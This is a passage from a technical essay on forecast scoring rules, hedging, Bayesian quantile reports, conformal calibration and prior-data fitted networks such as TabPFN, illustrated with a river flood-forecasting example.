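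The third analysis avoids these problems by changing only the width of each distribution. It compared simulated monthly maximum temperatures from 30 models in CMIP6, an international collection of climate simulations, with observations at 3,055 places for the northern summers of 1950 to 2014. It first shifted each simulated distribution to correct its mean. If a model's standard deviation was too large by some factor, the analysis also scored a version whose standard deviation was too small by the same factor, and vice versa.

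In all 30 models, making the wide forecasts too narrow lowered the average excess CRPS, and making the narrow forecasts too wide lowered the average excess log loss. The CRPS result would follow from the theorem if simulated and observed temperatures had distributions of the same shape. It held here even though the shapes differ.

The three analyses concern how a judge chooses among existing forecasts, so they are not evidence that anyone changed a forecast to suit the score.

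### A single quantile is different from CRPS

The engineer's loss is not CRPS. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) relates the two by a formula in which CRPS is twice the average of the quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1. A result about this average need not hold at any particular level, and here it fails at the level that matters most to the engineer.

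Take the standard normal outcome again. The table compares a report that is twice the true quantile with one that is half of it.

| Level | Excess loss, quantile doubled | Excess loss, quantile halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.061 | 0.054 |
| 0.975 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Average over all levels | 0.046 | 0.023 |

At 0.75, doubling costs three times as much as halving. At 0.975, halving costs more. The change comes at about 0.96.

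Doubling moves the report twice as far from the true quantile as halving does, which tends to increase its penalty. But the slope of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, which cannot exceed 1 − τ above the quantile. At level 0.975, each extra unit of height therefore adds at most 0.025 to the expected loss. Below the quantile the slope is much steeper, reaching 0.139 in magnitude at the halved report of 0.98, so halving is penalised more despite the shorter distance. At level 0.75, doubling is penalised more because the limit above the quantile is 0.25, too high to offset the longer distance.

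The usual score for a 95% interval gives a lower loss to an interval twice the right width than to one half the right width, while the usual score for a 90% interval gives a lower loss to the narrower one. CRPS ranks the two errors in the same order as the 90% score, because only 8% of quantile levels lie above 0.96 or below 0.04.

This clears up part of the dispute. Azizi and colleagues defend the quantile loss using the example of the 0.975 quantile, where reports that are too low are penalised more than reports that are too high. The theorems they are answering don't cover single quantile levels, and the best-known of them, on CRPS, shows the opposite asymmetry.

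### What people mean by hedging

Buchweitz and colleagues also claim that forecasters can hedge proper scores. Whether they can depends on the definition.

In everyday English, to hedge is to avoid committing oneself, so any forecast of a 70% chance of rain is a hedge. Wilson and Ebert start from this sense in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean* and contrast it with the definition that the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein gave in 1967, that hedging occurs "whenever a forecaster's judgment and forecast differ". By that definition, someone who believes the chance of rain is 50% is hedging if they say 20%, but not if they say 50%.

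Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call a score proper if a forecaster can never improve her expected score by hedging. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (2019) gives the same definition for forecasts of whole distributions. By definition, then, a proper score cannot reward hedging, as long as we compute the expected score from the forecaster's own beliefs.

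Other writers use "hedging" in different senses. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) studies contests in which only the top scorer wins. A forecaster who is far ahead can raise her chance of winning by making her score less variable, even though this worsens her expected score. Propriety doesn't rule this out, because she is no longer trying to minimise her expected loss. Some meteorologists also call a score hedgeable if relabelling past forecasts, once the outcomes are known, would have improved it. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, point out that changes made after the event have no bearing on what a forecaster should report beforehand. They recommend dropping the word and just saying whether a score is proper.

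Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who has a "firm opinion" that the distribution is G, but then asks what would happen if she were wrong. If the score penalises some errors more than others, she may move her report away from G to protect herself. By Murphy and Epstein's definition, this is hedging only if G is her judgment. If her judgment is "probably G, but perhaps something wider", it is less clear that reporting G would be honest.

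### Hedging against a change of scale

Their hedging theorems assume that the distribution changes between past and future. The forecaster has unlimited past data, so she knows the old distribution exactly. The next outcome will come from a distribution with the same shape but a different width. She doesn't know the new width, only that its logarithm is distributed symmetrically around the logarithm of the old width, so doubling is as likely as halving. She has to report a member of the same family, and the question is whether another member would score better than the old distribution.

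Generally she can. Under log loss, many families of distributions have an exact answer. For normal distributions with a known mean, the best report's variance is the average of the possible variances. That average is larger than the old variance whenever the logarithm of the width has a symmetric distribution, so she should widen her forecast. For CRPS and quadratic loss, they give a condition that determines whether she should widen or narrow it. With exponential outcomes, for example, she should report a wider distribution under CRPS and a narrower one under quadratic loss.

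Under CRPS the forecaster hedges towards the wider distribution, even though CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow, because forecast and truth have swapped roles. The judge compared two wrong forecasts with one true distribution, whereas the forecaster must choose one report for two possible truths. Suppose she reports a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Her excess CRPS is 0.092 if the true standard deviation is 2 and 0.046 if it is 1/2, so she widens her report. Under quadratic loss the excess is larger for the narrow truth, so she narrows it. Log loss is not symmetric between forecast and truth, and its excess is 0.807 for the wide truth and 0.318 for the narrow one.

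The same score can therefore lead a judge to pick overconfident forecasters and lead an uncertain forecaster to widen her intervals.

To see how far she should move, suppose the new standard deviation is 1/2 or 2 with equal probability. If she can only report a normal distribution with mean 0, her best standard deviation is:

| Loss | Best standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.46 |
| CRPS | 1.15 |
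| Quadratic loss | 0.86 |

The log-loss figure is the square root of the average variance, which is (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125. The forecaster gives three different answers even though all three losses are strictly proper and her information is the same each time. This is the strongest evidence for the view that the loss distorts the report.

### The same forecaster without the restriction

The Bayesian reply is that none of the three answers states what she believes. Half the time the outcome will come from the narrow normal distribution and half the time from the wide one, so her distribution for it is the equal mixture of the two. By the proof in the previous section, her best quantile reports are the quantiles of that mixture. Its cumulative distribution is

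G(q) = ½Φ(2q) + ½Φ(q/2).

For the 97.5% quantile, Φ(2q) is practically 1, so Φ(q/2) must be 0.95, which gives q = 3.29. For the 75% quantile, solving numerically gives q = 0.595. The next table compares the mixture with the old distribution and with the best normal report under log loss, using her own probabilities.

| Report | 75% quantile | Expected quantile loss | 97.5% quantile | Expected quantile loss | Expected log loss |
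|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old distribution | 0.674 | 0.432 | 1.96 | 0.136 | 1.98 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.46 | 0.983 | 0.449 | 2.86 | 0.106 | 1.80 |
| Mixture | 0.595 | 0.431 | 3.29 | 0.103 | 1.67 |

The mixture has the lowest loss in every column. Under log loss, the wider normal distribution achieves about 60% of the available improvement. At the 75% quantile, the wider normal does worse than the old forecast.

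Doubt about the scale moves the 97.5% quantile outwards and the 75% quantile inwards, as it did for the engineer who was unsure of her river's standard deviation. The mixture has more outcomes near zero than the old distribution, because of its narrow component, and more far from zero, because of its wide one. No normal distribution can match both quantiles, since matching the 75% quantile requires a standard deviation of 0.88 and matching the 97.5% quantile requires 1.68.

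The three losses gave different results because she could not report the mixture and had to compromise. Each loss weights errors in the centre and the tails differently, so a different compromise minimises her expected loss under each. If the rules of the exercise let her report the mixture, it is her best report under log loss, CRPS and quadratic loss. Savage's claim that an ideal subject gives the same answers under every proper scoring rule then holds here.

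Wilson and Ebert describe a more familiar version of the same restriction. A forecaster who may only say "rain" or "no rain" almost always says something she doesn't believe, because she is rarely certain. If she may state probabilities, she avoids the extremes and her scores usually improve. They point out that this is because she can now say what she thinks, not because she has learned to game the score.

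The engineer is not under this restriction if she only has to report two quantiles, because she can choose any two numbers. If the spread of her river's peaks might have changed in this way, she could report her best estimate of the mean plus or minus 3.29 metres, ignoring her uncertainty about the mean, as the example does. The restriction affects people who fit one family of distributions by computer and publish the fitted distribution unchanged.

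### Where the two sides disagree

Buchweitz and colleagues agree that the mixture has the lowest expected loss under a proper score if the forecaster knows the probabilities of the possible shifts. They set it aside because their forecaster knows only that the shift is symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

She needs only that to know which way to move, which is a real advantage of their theorems, but it is not enough to determine how far. Suppose the standard deviation will in fact change only by a factor of 1.1, up or down with equal probability. The best normal report under log loss then has a standard deviation of 1.009. If she reports 1.46 because she fears a factor of 2, her expected log loss is 0.107 higher than if she had stayed at 1. No fixed step away from the old distribution helps under every symmetric shift, because the shift may be too small to justify it.

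She therefore has to judge how large a shift is likely to be before she can hedge well. Even a rough judgement gives her probabilities for the shift, which she can use to work out a mixture. Someone who refuses to assign probabilities can still learn the right direction from the theorem, but she can't calculate an expected gain for any particular report.

Buchweitz and colleagues also say that propriety formally guarantees honest forecasting only in the rare case where the forecaster knows the true distribution with certainty. This is too strong, because the guarantee also covers a forecaster's opinion. They acknowledge this later, when they describe the older tradition that treats forecasts as subjective probabilities. They object there that, in practice, forecasts are rarely anyone's subjective probabilities, for example because the model behind them is wrong.

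The practical objection is a good one, but "hedging" is the wrong word for what it describes. If a health agency publishes the output of a fitted model and its staff suspect that conditions have changed, the output is not what they believe. Widening the forecast to allow for their doubts brings it closer to their beliefs, and a proper score rewards them for it. A Bayesian has no reason to object to this. Distortion arises instead when they have to choose from a family of distributions that doesn't contain their actual opinion, and the choice of loss then determines which wrong distribution they report.

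The Bayesian argument does not answer the first half of the objection, about which wrong forecasts win, because it identifies the best report but does not rank the others. If nobody's forecast is right, contests scored by CRPS and by log loss can have different winners, and the difference is predictable. Teams that know this can choose their methods accordingly, and an agency that picks its supplier by average CRPS may end up with overconfident forecasts even if every supplier is honest.

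The scaling behind the proof also matters when a judge averages over several tasks. Suppose two rivers have normally distributed peaks with standard deviations of 1 and 2 metres, and a forecaster knows both distributions exactly. Her expected loss on the 97.5% quantile is 0.058 for the calmer river and 0.117 for the other, an average of 0.088. If she forecasts only the calmer river, her average falls by a third to 0.058, although her forecasts are no better. CRPS, quadratic loss and log loss would also reward her for leaving out the more variable river. These three rules differ only in how they scale excess loss, which is zero for her on both rivers. If she overstated both standard deviations by half, her excess loss on the more variable river would be twice that on the calmer one under CRPS, half of it under quadratic loss, and equal to it under log loss.

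A proper score does not stop a forecaster from skipping the harder tasks, because propriety concerns only what she reports on the tasks she takes on. Missing forecasts are common. Buchweitz and colleagues cite a study of the Covid-19 Forecast Hub in which only 28 of 71 forecasters had submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

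## Fitting a model and scoring a forecaster: what the data show

The Bayesian argument concerns the forecaster's expected loss under her own posterior, which nobody can observe. People who fit models or judge forecasters use other averages. Fitting software averages the loss over the training data, the records used to fit the model, while testers average it over held-out data, which the fitting did not use. Since 2021, researchers have also trained neural networks to minimize the average loss over many forecasting tasks simulated from a prior.

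The best report is the τ-quantile of whichever distribution the loss is averaged over. The loss therefore rewards a forecaster for allowing for epistemic uncertainty only if that distribution includes epistemic uncertainty.

### Training data and held-out data

Suppose the engineer ignores her model and looks for the number q with the lowest average quantile loss on her three recorded peaks, at τ = 0.975. This treats the three records as the only possible peaks, each with probability one third. F(q) is at most 2/3, which is below τ, until q reaches the highest record, so the loss falls up to that point and rises after it. Her estimate of the 97.5% quantile is therefore the highest record. Next spring's peak has a 25% chance of being the highest of the four, so it will exceed her estimate with that probability rather than 2.5%.

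Held-out data can correct this. Suppose a regional office has records of three yearly peaks from each of many rivers. The rivers have different mean peaks, but each river's yearly peaks have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The office reports each river's 97.5% quantile as the average of its three recorded peaks plus a margin c, which is the same for every river.

If the office chooses c by the loss on the training data, it bases c on how far the records lie from their own average. Those distances have a variance of only 2/3, because each record pulls the average towards itself. A new peak differs from the average with variance 4/3, of which 1 comes from the yearly variation and 1/3 from the error in the average.

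| Margin c (metres) | How the office might arrive at it | Loss on the training data | Loss on new peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | Lowest training loss | 0.0477 | 0.0837 |
| 1.96 | Correct for the yearly variation alone | 0.0512 | 0.0703 |
| 2.26 | Lowest held-out loss | 0.0573 | 0.0675 |

The margins rank in opposite orders on training loss and held-out loss. Training loss is lowest with a margin that is too small even for the yearly variation, while held-out loss is lowest with 2.26, the margin that gives 95% coverage.

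*Directly Optimizing Calibrated Test-Time Uncertainty* (Stein Brito) builds a method on this contrast using log loss. The method fits one noise term to the training data, then a second, called generalization noise, to held-out data. On the office's rivers, each term would have variance 2/3. These add up to the correct total of 4/3, but they don't match the aleatoric and epistemic variances, which are 1 and 1/3.

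The held-out average covers the errors that the office actually makes, while the theorem averages over the errors that the forecaster thinks possible. The held-out average needs many rivers to work. If the office tested a single river on 1,000 further peaks, and the three-year average there happened to be half a metre too high, the best margin would be 1.46. That margin would correct for the error on this river but would not show how large such errors usually are.

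### Choosing a margin by coverage

The office could also set its margin by counting instead of using the loss. Suppose it has 99 held-out peaks from 99 rivers and sorts them by their distance from the forecast centre. If a new river is like the others, its peak's distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. That distance therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99, which the office can use as its margin.

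This is split conformal calibration. With n held-out points and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the distance ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With fewer than 19 held-out points, a 95% interval would have to be infinitely wide. The method does not need a correct model, but it requires the held-out and new points to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. This assumption fails if the rivers change.

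The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out points, the true coverage of the finished intervals varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The guarantee averages over inputs too. No method can guarantee 95% coverage at every input for every distribution unless its intervals are infinitely wide.

### CLEAR

Azizi and colleagues combine coverage and loss in CLEAR, short for Calibrated Learning for Epistemic and Aleatoric Risk. At an input x, the interval is

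f(x) ± (γ₁ a(x) + γ₂ e(x)),

where f(x) is a central forecast, a(x) a margin for noise and e(x) a margin for ignorance. (The margins above and below the centre can differ.)

To get e(x), they fit the same kind of model 100 times, each time to a random resample of the training data. The median of the 100 predictions is f(x), and e(x) is the distance from f(x) to their outer quantiles. e(x) is large where the models' predictions differ widely, usually because there is little training data nearby. To get a(x), they fit a quantile model to the residuals, the differences between the training outcomes and f(x).

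The two factors, γ₁ and γ₂, then correct the scale of each margin. CLEAR tries about 4,000 values of their ratio, λ = γ₂/γ₁, from 0 to 100. For each value, it finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the λ with the lowest held-out quantile loss. By default it uses the same held-out data for both steps, which breaks the conformal guarantee. A stricter version restores the guarantee by using separate held-out data for each step.

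Many earlier methods fix the ratio at 1 or leave out e(x). Because they adjust only one factor, they can meet the overall coverage target and still produce intervals that are too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

Azizi and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 points, with one input, normally distributed around zero, and noise of constant size. They trained on 3,500 points from each set and aimed for 90% coverage. About nine of those training points would have inputs more than 3 from zero, and usually none would have inputs more than 4 from zero.

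The intervals based on noise alone had good coverage near the centre but too little far from it. Those based on the ensemble alone, scaled up to meet the target, covered slightly too little near the centre and became much too wide at the edges. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. Tests with varying noise and with up to 20 inputs gave similar results.

The problem would barely show in overall coverage. In one simulation where the noise grew with distance from the centre, intervals of constant width covered at most about 70% of outcomes more than 2 units out. Only 4.6% of points lie that far out, so 91% coverage of the rest is enough to reach 90% overall.

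### Seventeen real data sets

The second test used 17 public data sets on subjects such as house prices, energy use and materials. Azizi and colleagues randomly split each one ten times into training, held-out and test data. They compared CLEAR's 95% intervals with those from three simpler methods, each also calibrated for coverage.

| Method | Quantile loss compared with CLEAR | Width compared with CLEAR, at equal coverage |
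|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread alone | 15.8% higher | 17.5% wider |
| Quantile model of the outcomes | 34.4% higher | 28.3% wider |
| Quantile model of the residuals | 9.4% higher | 3% wider |

CLEAR did best on 15 of the 17 datasets. In a version that used neural networks for both parts, its quantile loss was 24% lower than that of the calibrated ensemble alone and 10% lower than that of the calibrated quantile network alone.

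The 9.4% figure is the most informative about whether the loss rewards an allowance for ignorance, because the method in the last row uses the same central forecast and noise estimate as CLEAR but leaves out the ensemble's spread. The 34.4% figure also includes the benefit of modelling residuals instead of outcomes, which has little to do with epistemic uncertainty.

The gain varies a lot between data sets. In one stricter version of the experiment, with separate data for λ and for coverage, leaving out the ensemble's spread raised the quantile loss on Miami house prices from 3,800 to 6,800 but lowered it slightly on insurance charges, from 410 to 390.

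### Does the ratio measure ignorance?

If λ reflects how much the forecaster doesn't know, it should rise when she has less data. Azizi and colleagues tested this on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, with about 80 predictors and a target of 90% coverage. In one test they used only the two best predictors, and in another they used all the predictors but only part of the training data.

| Data | λ | γ₁ | Loss, CLEAR | Loss, ensemble alone | Loss, quantile regression alone |
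|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictors | 0.64 | 0.99 | 3,131 | 3,818 | 3,448 |
| All predictors | 14.45 | 0.13 | 1,923 | 1,922 | 2,194 |
| All predictors, 50% of data | 17.97 | 0.09 | 1,975 | 1,978 | 2,438 |
| All predictors, 20% of data | 100 | 0.01 | 2,024 | 2,026 | 2,645 |

The ratio λ does rise, from 14.45 to 100, which is the highest value in the search grid, so the best ratio may be higher still. The paper takes this rise as evidence that CLEAR accurately measures the extra epistemic uncertainty, but the factors suggest a different explanation. The factor on the ensemble's spread, γ₂ = λγ₁, fell from about 1.9 to about 1. The ratio rose because the factor on the noise margin, γ₁, fell faster, from 0.13 to 0.01.

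This could mean that the noise estimate had become unreliable. With a fifth of the data, the loss rose by 21% for quantile regression alone but by only 5% for the ensemble alone. Azizi and colleagues describe λ as compensating when one of the two estimates fails. The ensemble's spread had also grown nearly fivefold relative to the noise estimate, so ignorance probably explains part of the change. The final intervals were only 6% wider than with all the data.

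The ratio λ is also unstable. In the stricter version of the 17-data-set experiment, λ reached 100 in at least one of the ten random splits on seven of the data sets. On a set of insurance claims it ranged from 0 to 100, the full grid. Two values of λ can give almost the same intervals and the same loss, because one margin can substitute for the other if it is scaled up far enough.

### How far this supports the theorem

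In these experiments, intervals that widened where refitted models disagreed had lower held-out quantile loss, as we would expect from the Bayesian argument. The experiments do not test that argument directly, because CLEAR's intervals are not posterior predictive quantiles. CLEAR has no prior, and it adds two margins, whereas a Bayesian would take a quantile of an average distribution.

The difference matters even when both margins are exactly right, because no single choice of γ₁ and γ₂ gives the right margin at every depth. In the snow-depth example, where the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2 metres, the engineer's best margins are 2.19 and 4.38. CLEAR's formula matches both if γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.745. But at a depth where she knew the mean exactly, the same values would give a margin of 1.46 instead of 1.96 and cover only 86% of outcomes.

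The comparison also favours CLEAR because quantile loss is used both to choose λ and to score the result. CLEAR wasn't fitted to the test data, which are separate, but nobody tuned the three simpler methods for this loss. Azizi and colleagues prove that with unlimited held-out data, CLEAR's quantile loss can't be higher than if the same formula used a fixed ratio from the grid. Some of its advantage therefore comes from how λ is chosen. The narrower widths are a partial check, and a 3% difference from the residual method is much less impressive than 9.4%.

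### Networks trained on simulated tasks

Another kind of training reproduces the theorem's average almost exactly. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, which learn to forecast from simulated data sets. For the engineer's river, the training would go like this:

1. Draw a mean θ from the engineer's prior.
2. Simulate three peaks from a river with that mean, and call them D. Simulate a fourth peak, y.
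3. Give the network D, score its forecast against y with a proper loss, and adjust the network slightly to lower the loss.
4. Repeat with a new θ.

Nobody computes a posterior at any point. To see why the network approaches the Bayesian answer anyway, write its report as q(D) and group the simulations by D. The average loss is

∫ p(D) [ ∫ L(q(D), y) p(y | D) dy ] dD.

Simulations that produced the same D came from different values of θ, in the proportions that Bayes' theorem gives. So p(y | D) is the posterior predictive distribution. The network can give a different report for each D, so it minimises the average loss by minimising the inner integral for each D separately. Under quantile loss, that means reporting the posterior predictive quantile.

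In the river example, the network should learn to multiply the average of the records by 3, add 5, divide by 4, and then add 2.19 metres. When the records average 5 metres, this gives the engineer's figure of 7.19 metres. Because this rule uses the prior, its expected loss over simulated rivers is 0.0653, lower than the 0.0675 for the office's rule of adding 2.26 metres to the average.

Müller and colleagues give the derivation for log loss. The average loss is then

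E[KL(p(· | D) ‖ q(· | D))] + a constant,

where q(· | D) is the network's distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the excess log loss. The constant doesn't depend on the network. Every reduction in the training loss therefore brings the forecasts closer, on average, to the posterior predictive distribution. *Position* (2025), which argues for this approach to Bayesian prediction, points out that the expensive training happens only once for each prior. After that, the network can forecast from a new data set without any further fitting.

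The guarantee holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the answer and training finds that answer. It also covers only data sets that the prior can produce, as *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) specifies. That paper uses the same method to estimate the proportions of foods in a diet.

The best-known networks of this kind, the TabPFN series, forecast a missing value in a table from the other rows. TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 divide the range of outcomes into bins, output a probability for each bin, and train on log loss. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to output 999 quantiles, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999. The training loss is the sum of the 999 quantile losses, averaged over simulated tasks, so the theorem applies to each output separately.

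### How close the networks come

In some problems, a network's predictions can be compared with the exact Bayesian answer. Müller and colleagues did this with Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves whose posterior predictive distribution has a formula. The network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they got closer as it trained on more simulated data sets. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for estimating parameters when the prior is one of 2, 5 or 10 known candidates. The difference between the network's estimate and the exact Bayesian estimate was small compared with the error of the Bayesian estimate.

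Realistic priors have no such formula. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) note in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that the reference method in earlier tests of this kind did worse than the network, so it couldn't be used to measure how far the network was from the right answer. They built a stronger reference with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a posterior by drawing many parameter values from it. For each task they ran 24 chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps.

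The main test used data sets of 4 to 4,096 rows, with yes-or-no outcomes generated by small random neural networks. The trained network's log loss was only slightly higher than the reference's. Most of the gap came from a small share of inputs where "yes" and "no" were hard to separate. With 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the total divergence.

The network was close to the reference on average, but with 4,096 rows its probability lay outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of the inputs. Its forecasts were still about as well calibrated overall as the reference's. A network can therefore nearly meet the coverage standard without meeting the belief standard, which requires it to output the posterior predictive probabilities.

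For numerical outcomes, Hülskamp and colleagues used the TabICLv2 design with its 999 quantiles, which is the most direct test of the kind of network people train on quantile loss. Its CRPS nearly matched the reference's at every data set size. Its log loss was worse, mainly because a density depends on the gaps between neighbouring quantiles, where small errors matter a lot.

The remaining gap at intermediate sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. On these tasks the exact posterior narrows quickly, and the network extracted less from the data. Its median was further from the true function, but its predictive distribution was also wider. Training on simulated tasks penalises intervals that are too narrow for the network's errors, so a network that makes larger errors than an exact Bayesian needs wider intervals.

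CRPS is a weak test of the outer quantiles, though. For a normal outcome, the levels below 2.5% and above 97.5% contribute only about 0.6% of a correct forecast's expected CRPS. A network could have sizeable errors at the engineer's two levels and still nearly match the reference's CRPS.

The newest comparison on real data has the same limitation. *TabPFN-3* (2026) ranks its network first on average quantile loss at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, ahead of TabICLv2 and three methods fitted separately to each data set. TabPFN-3 outputs bins, so a network can do well on quantile loss without outputting quantiles. This fits the theory that every strictly proper score leads to the same posterior predictive distribution. But the two networks also differ in other ways, and real data sets provide no exact posterior to compare them with.

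A given prior and data set have only one posterior predictive distribution, so one can still check whether networks trained on the same prior agree. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several small versions of TabICLv2 that differed only in their random starting points and simulated data. On real classification tasks, pairs of them disagreed about the most likely class in 7.6% of cases, and more training data barely reduced this. Averaging the forecasts of eight full-size networks beat the average single network on all 51 real data sets they tried. Such averaging could not improve on the exact Bayesian answer for tasks drawn from the prior, but on real tasks some of the gain may come from a mismatch with the prior.

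The networks also do worse on inputs that were rare in training. Hülskamp and colleagues stretched the inputs by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3. The correct Bayesian answer still followed from the same prior on the outcomes, but the networks' gap to the reference grew with the stretch for every data set of 64 rows or more.

Even a perfectly trained network would report the quantiles that follow from its designers' prior. Qu and colleagues designed their prior, mostly without experimental feedback, to produce as many kinds of data set as possible. If the engineer entered her three peaks, the network's answer would be based on that mixture of simulated tasks and would not use her knowledge that similar rivers peak at around 5 metres.

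## When the prior is wrong: an honest report can be a poor forecast

In the Bayesian argument, the forecaster calculates expected loss from her own beliefs, so she has just as much reason to report them when she is badly mistaken about θ as when she is nearly right. She expects a good score in both cases, but she probably won't get one if she is badly mistaken.

### Four records and a confident prior

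Suppose a regional formula predicts a river's mean yearly peak from its rainfall and the size of its catchment. The engineer measures her river's yearly peaks as departures from that prediction, in metres. Each departure is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. She trusts the formula, so her prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives a 95% chance that the formula is within a metre of the river's true mean peak. She has four records.

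Her prior has the same weight as four extra records of exactly 0. Her posterior mean is therefore half the average of the real records, and her posterior variance is 1/8. Her 95% interval for the next peak extends 1.96 × √1.125 = 2.08 metres on either side of the posterior mean.

Suppose the formula doesn't suit this river, and θ is 2. If the four records average 2, she reports −1.08 and 3.08, while the true quantiles are 0.04 and 3.96. Over repeated sets of four records, the next peak minus her posterior mean is normal with mean 1 and variance 1 + 1/16. The table gives the results for this θ and three others.

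| True θ | Coverage of her 95% interval | Expected loss on the 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0.060 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.068 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.199 |

For two intervals that ignore the engineer's prior, coverage and expected loss do not depend on θ. The plug-in interval, the average of the records ± 1.96, has 92% coverage and an expected loss of 0.067. The flat-prior interval, the average ± 2.19, has 95% coverage and an expected loss of 0.065. If θ is 2, she would have done better with either.

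Surprising records do not make her interval wider. In this model, the posterior variance depends only on how many records she has, so she reports ± 2.08 whether they average 0 or 2. In both cases she expects a loss of 0.062.

The predictive interval hides much of her error. Her 95% interval for θ itself extends only 0.69 metres either side of her posterior mean, and when θ is 2 it contains θ just 11% of the time. The predictive interval's coverage is much higher because most of its width comes from the yearly variation, which she has right.

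Her prior helps if it is roughly correct. Her report has a lower expected loss than the flat-prior report as long as θ is within about 0.87 of zero, which has a 92% chance under her prior. But using her prior lowers the expected loss by at most about 0.005, while at θ = 2 it raises the expected loss by 0.040, eight times as much. If θ could only be 0 or 2 and she had to choose between these two reports, she should choose the flat-prior one if she gave θ = 2 more than an 11% chance.

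### How fast the records correct the prior

There are always four imaginary records at zero, so their influence fades as real records accumulate. With n real records and θ = 2, the imaginary ones lower the centre of her interval by 8/(n + 4) metres on average.

| Records | Average pull on the centre (metres) | Coverage | Loss, her prior | Loss, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 85.1% | 0.1055 | 0.0653 |
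| 16 | 0.40 | 93.4% | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |
| 36 | 0.20 | 94.6% | 0.0604 | 0.0593 |
| 96 | 0.08 | 94.9% | 0.0589 | 0.0587 |

Once there are many records, the gap between the two losses shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of records. But the engineer gets only one record a year, so reaching sixteen will take twelve more years, and her forecasts during that time will be worse than they need to be. A more confident prior would take longer to correct. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would weigh as much as 100 records at zero, and after 96 years of real records her 95% interval would still cover only 83% of peaks.

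The same arithmetic shows how two forecasters come to agree. Suppose a colleague's prior is centred on 2 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation. After n shared records, the centres of their intervals are 8/(n + 4) metres apart, which is 1 metre after four records and 8 centimetres after 96. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. If a second person gives positive probability to every event that the first does, the first is certain that their forecasts of the whole future will eventually become almost identical.

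This theorem on the merging of opinions answers the complaint that priors are arbitrary, but only in the long run, and it doesn't specify how long that is. It also concerns agreement rather than accuracy. Two engineers who both trust the formula agree from the first day, even though both are wrong about this river.

The engineer can protect herself without misreporting her belief if her belief includes some doubt. Suppose she gives a 95% chance that the formula works as well as her original prior implies, and a 5% chance that it is nearly useless on this river, in which case θ has a standard deviation of 5. If the four records average 0, the probability that the formula is nearly useless falls below 1% and hardly affects her report. If they average 2, that probability rises to 27%, and her 97.5% quantile is 3.60 instead of the 3.08 her original prior would give. If they average 3, it rises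 to 98%, and the quantile is 5.15 instead of 3.58.

Under the engineer's original prior, there was only a 0.5% chance that the records would average 2 or more in either direction. If she would stop trusting the formula after seeing such records, she had some doubt about it all along, so a prior that leaves out this doubt is also a poor description of what she believes.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

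Even with a bad prior, a coherent forecaster cannot suspect that her intervals are unreliable, as Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A coherent forecaster draws all her probabilities from a single joint distribution and updates them by conditioning on what she has seen. She is therefore certain that, in the long run, it will rain on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

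For intervals the proof is short:

1. Each year, the engineer computes a 95% interval from her current beliefs.
2. By construction, she gives a 95% chance that the next peak will fall inside it, whatever has happened so far.
3. By her own probabilities, her hits are therefore independent trials with a 95% chance of success.
4. By the law of large numbers, she is certain that the long-run share of hits will be 95%.

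None of these steps uses her prior, so she would be just as certain if she had centred it on 100 metres. Dawid's full theorem also covers any subset of forecasts, as long as a rule picks each one before its outcome is known. For instance, she is certain that her intervals will cover 95% of the peaks that follow a dry winter.

Dawid regards this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated, and no sensible forecaster would be certain that she was. Suppose 80% of a long run of outcomes have exceeded a forecaster's stated medians. If she is coherent, she has to attribute this to chance. Each median already took account of all the earlier outcomes, so she can't shift her forecasts upwards to correct for the pattern. Dawid concludes that recalibrating sequential forecasts is incoherent.

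Her certainty is justified if her model contains the true distribution and her prior gives some probability to every region of θ. Dawid shows that, under mild conditions, the posterior then concentrates around the true θ and her forecasts actually become calibrated. But this guarantee is weak because it covers only the long-run average. If θ is 2 and the engineer starts forecasting before the first record, she can expect fewer than two misses beyond the 5% she planned for over an endless series of years, with about half of them in the first four years. That few misses don't affect the average, so she would be perfectly calibrated in Dawid's sense even though her forecasts were poor when she knew least.

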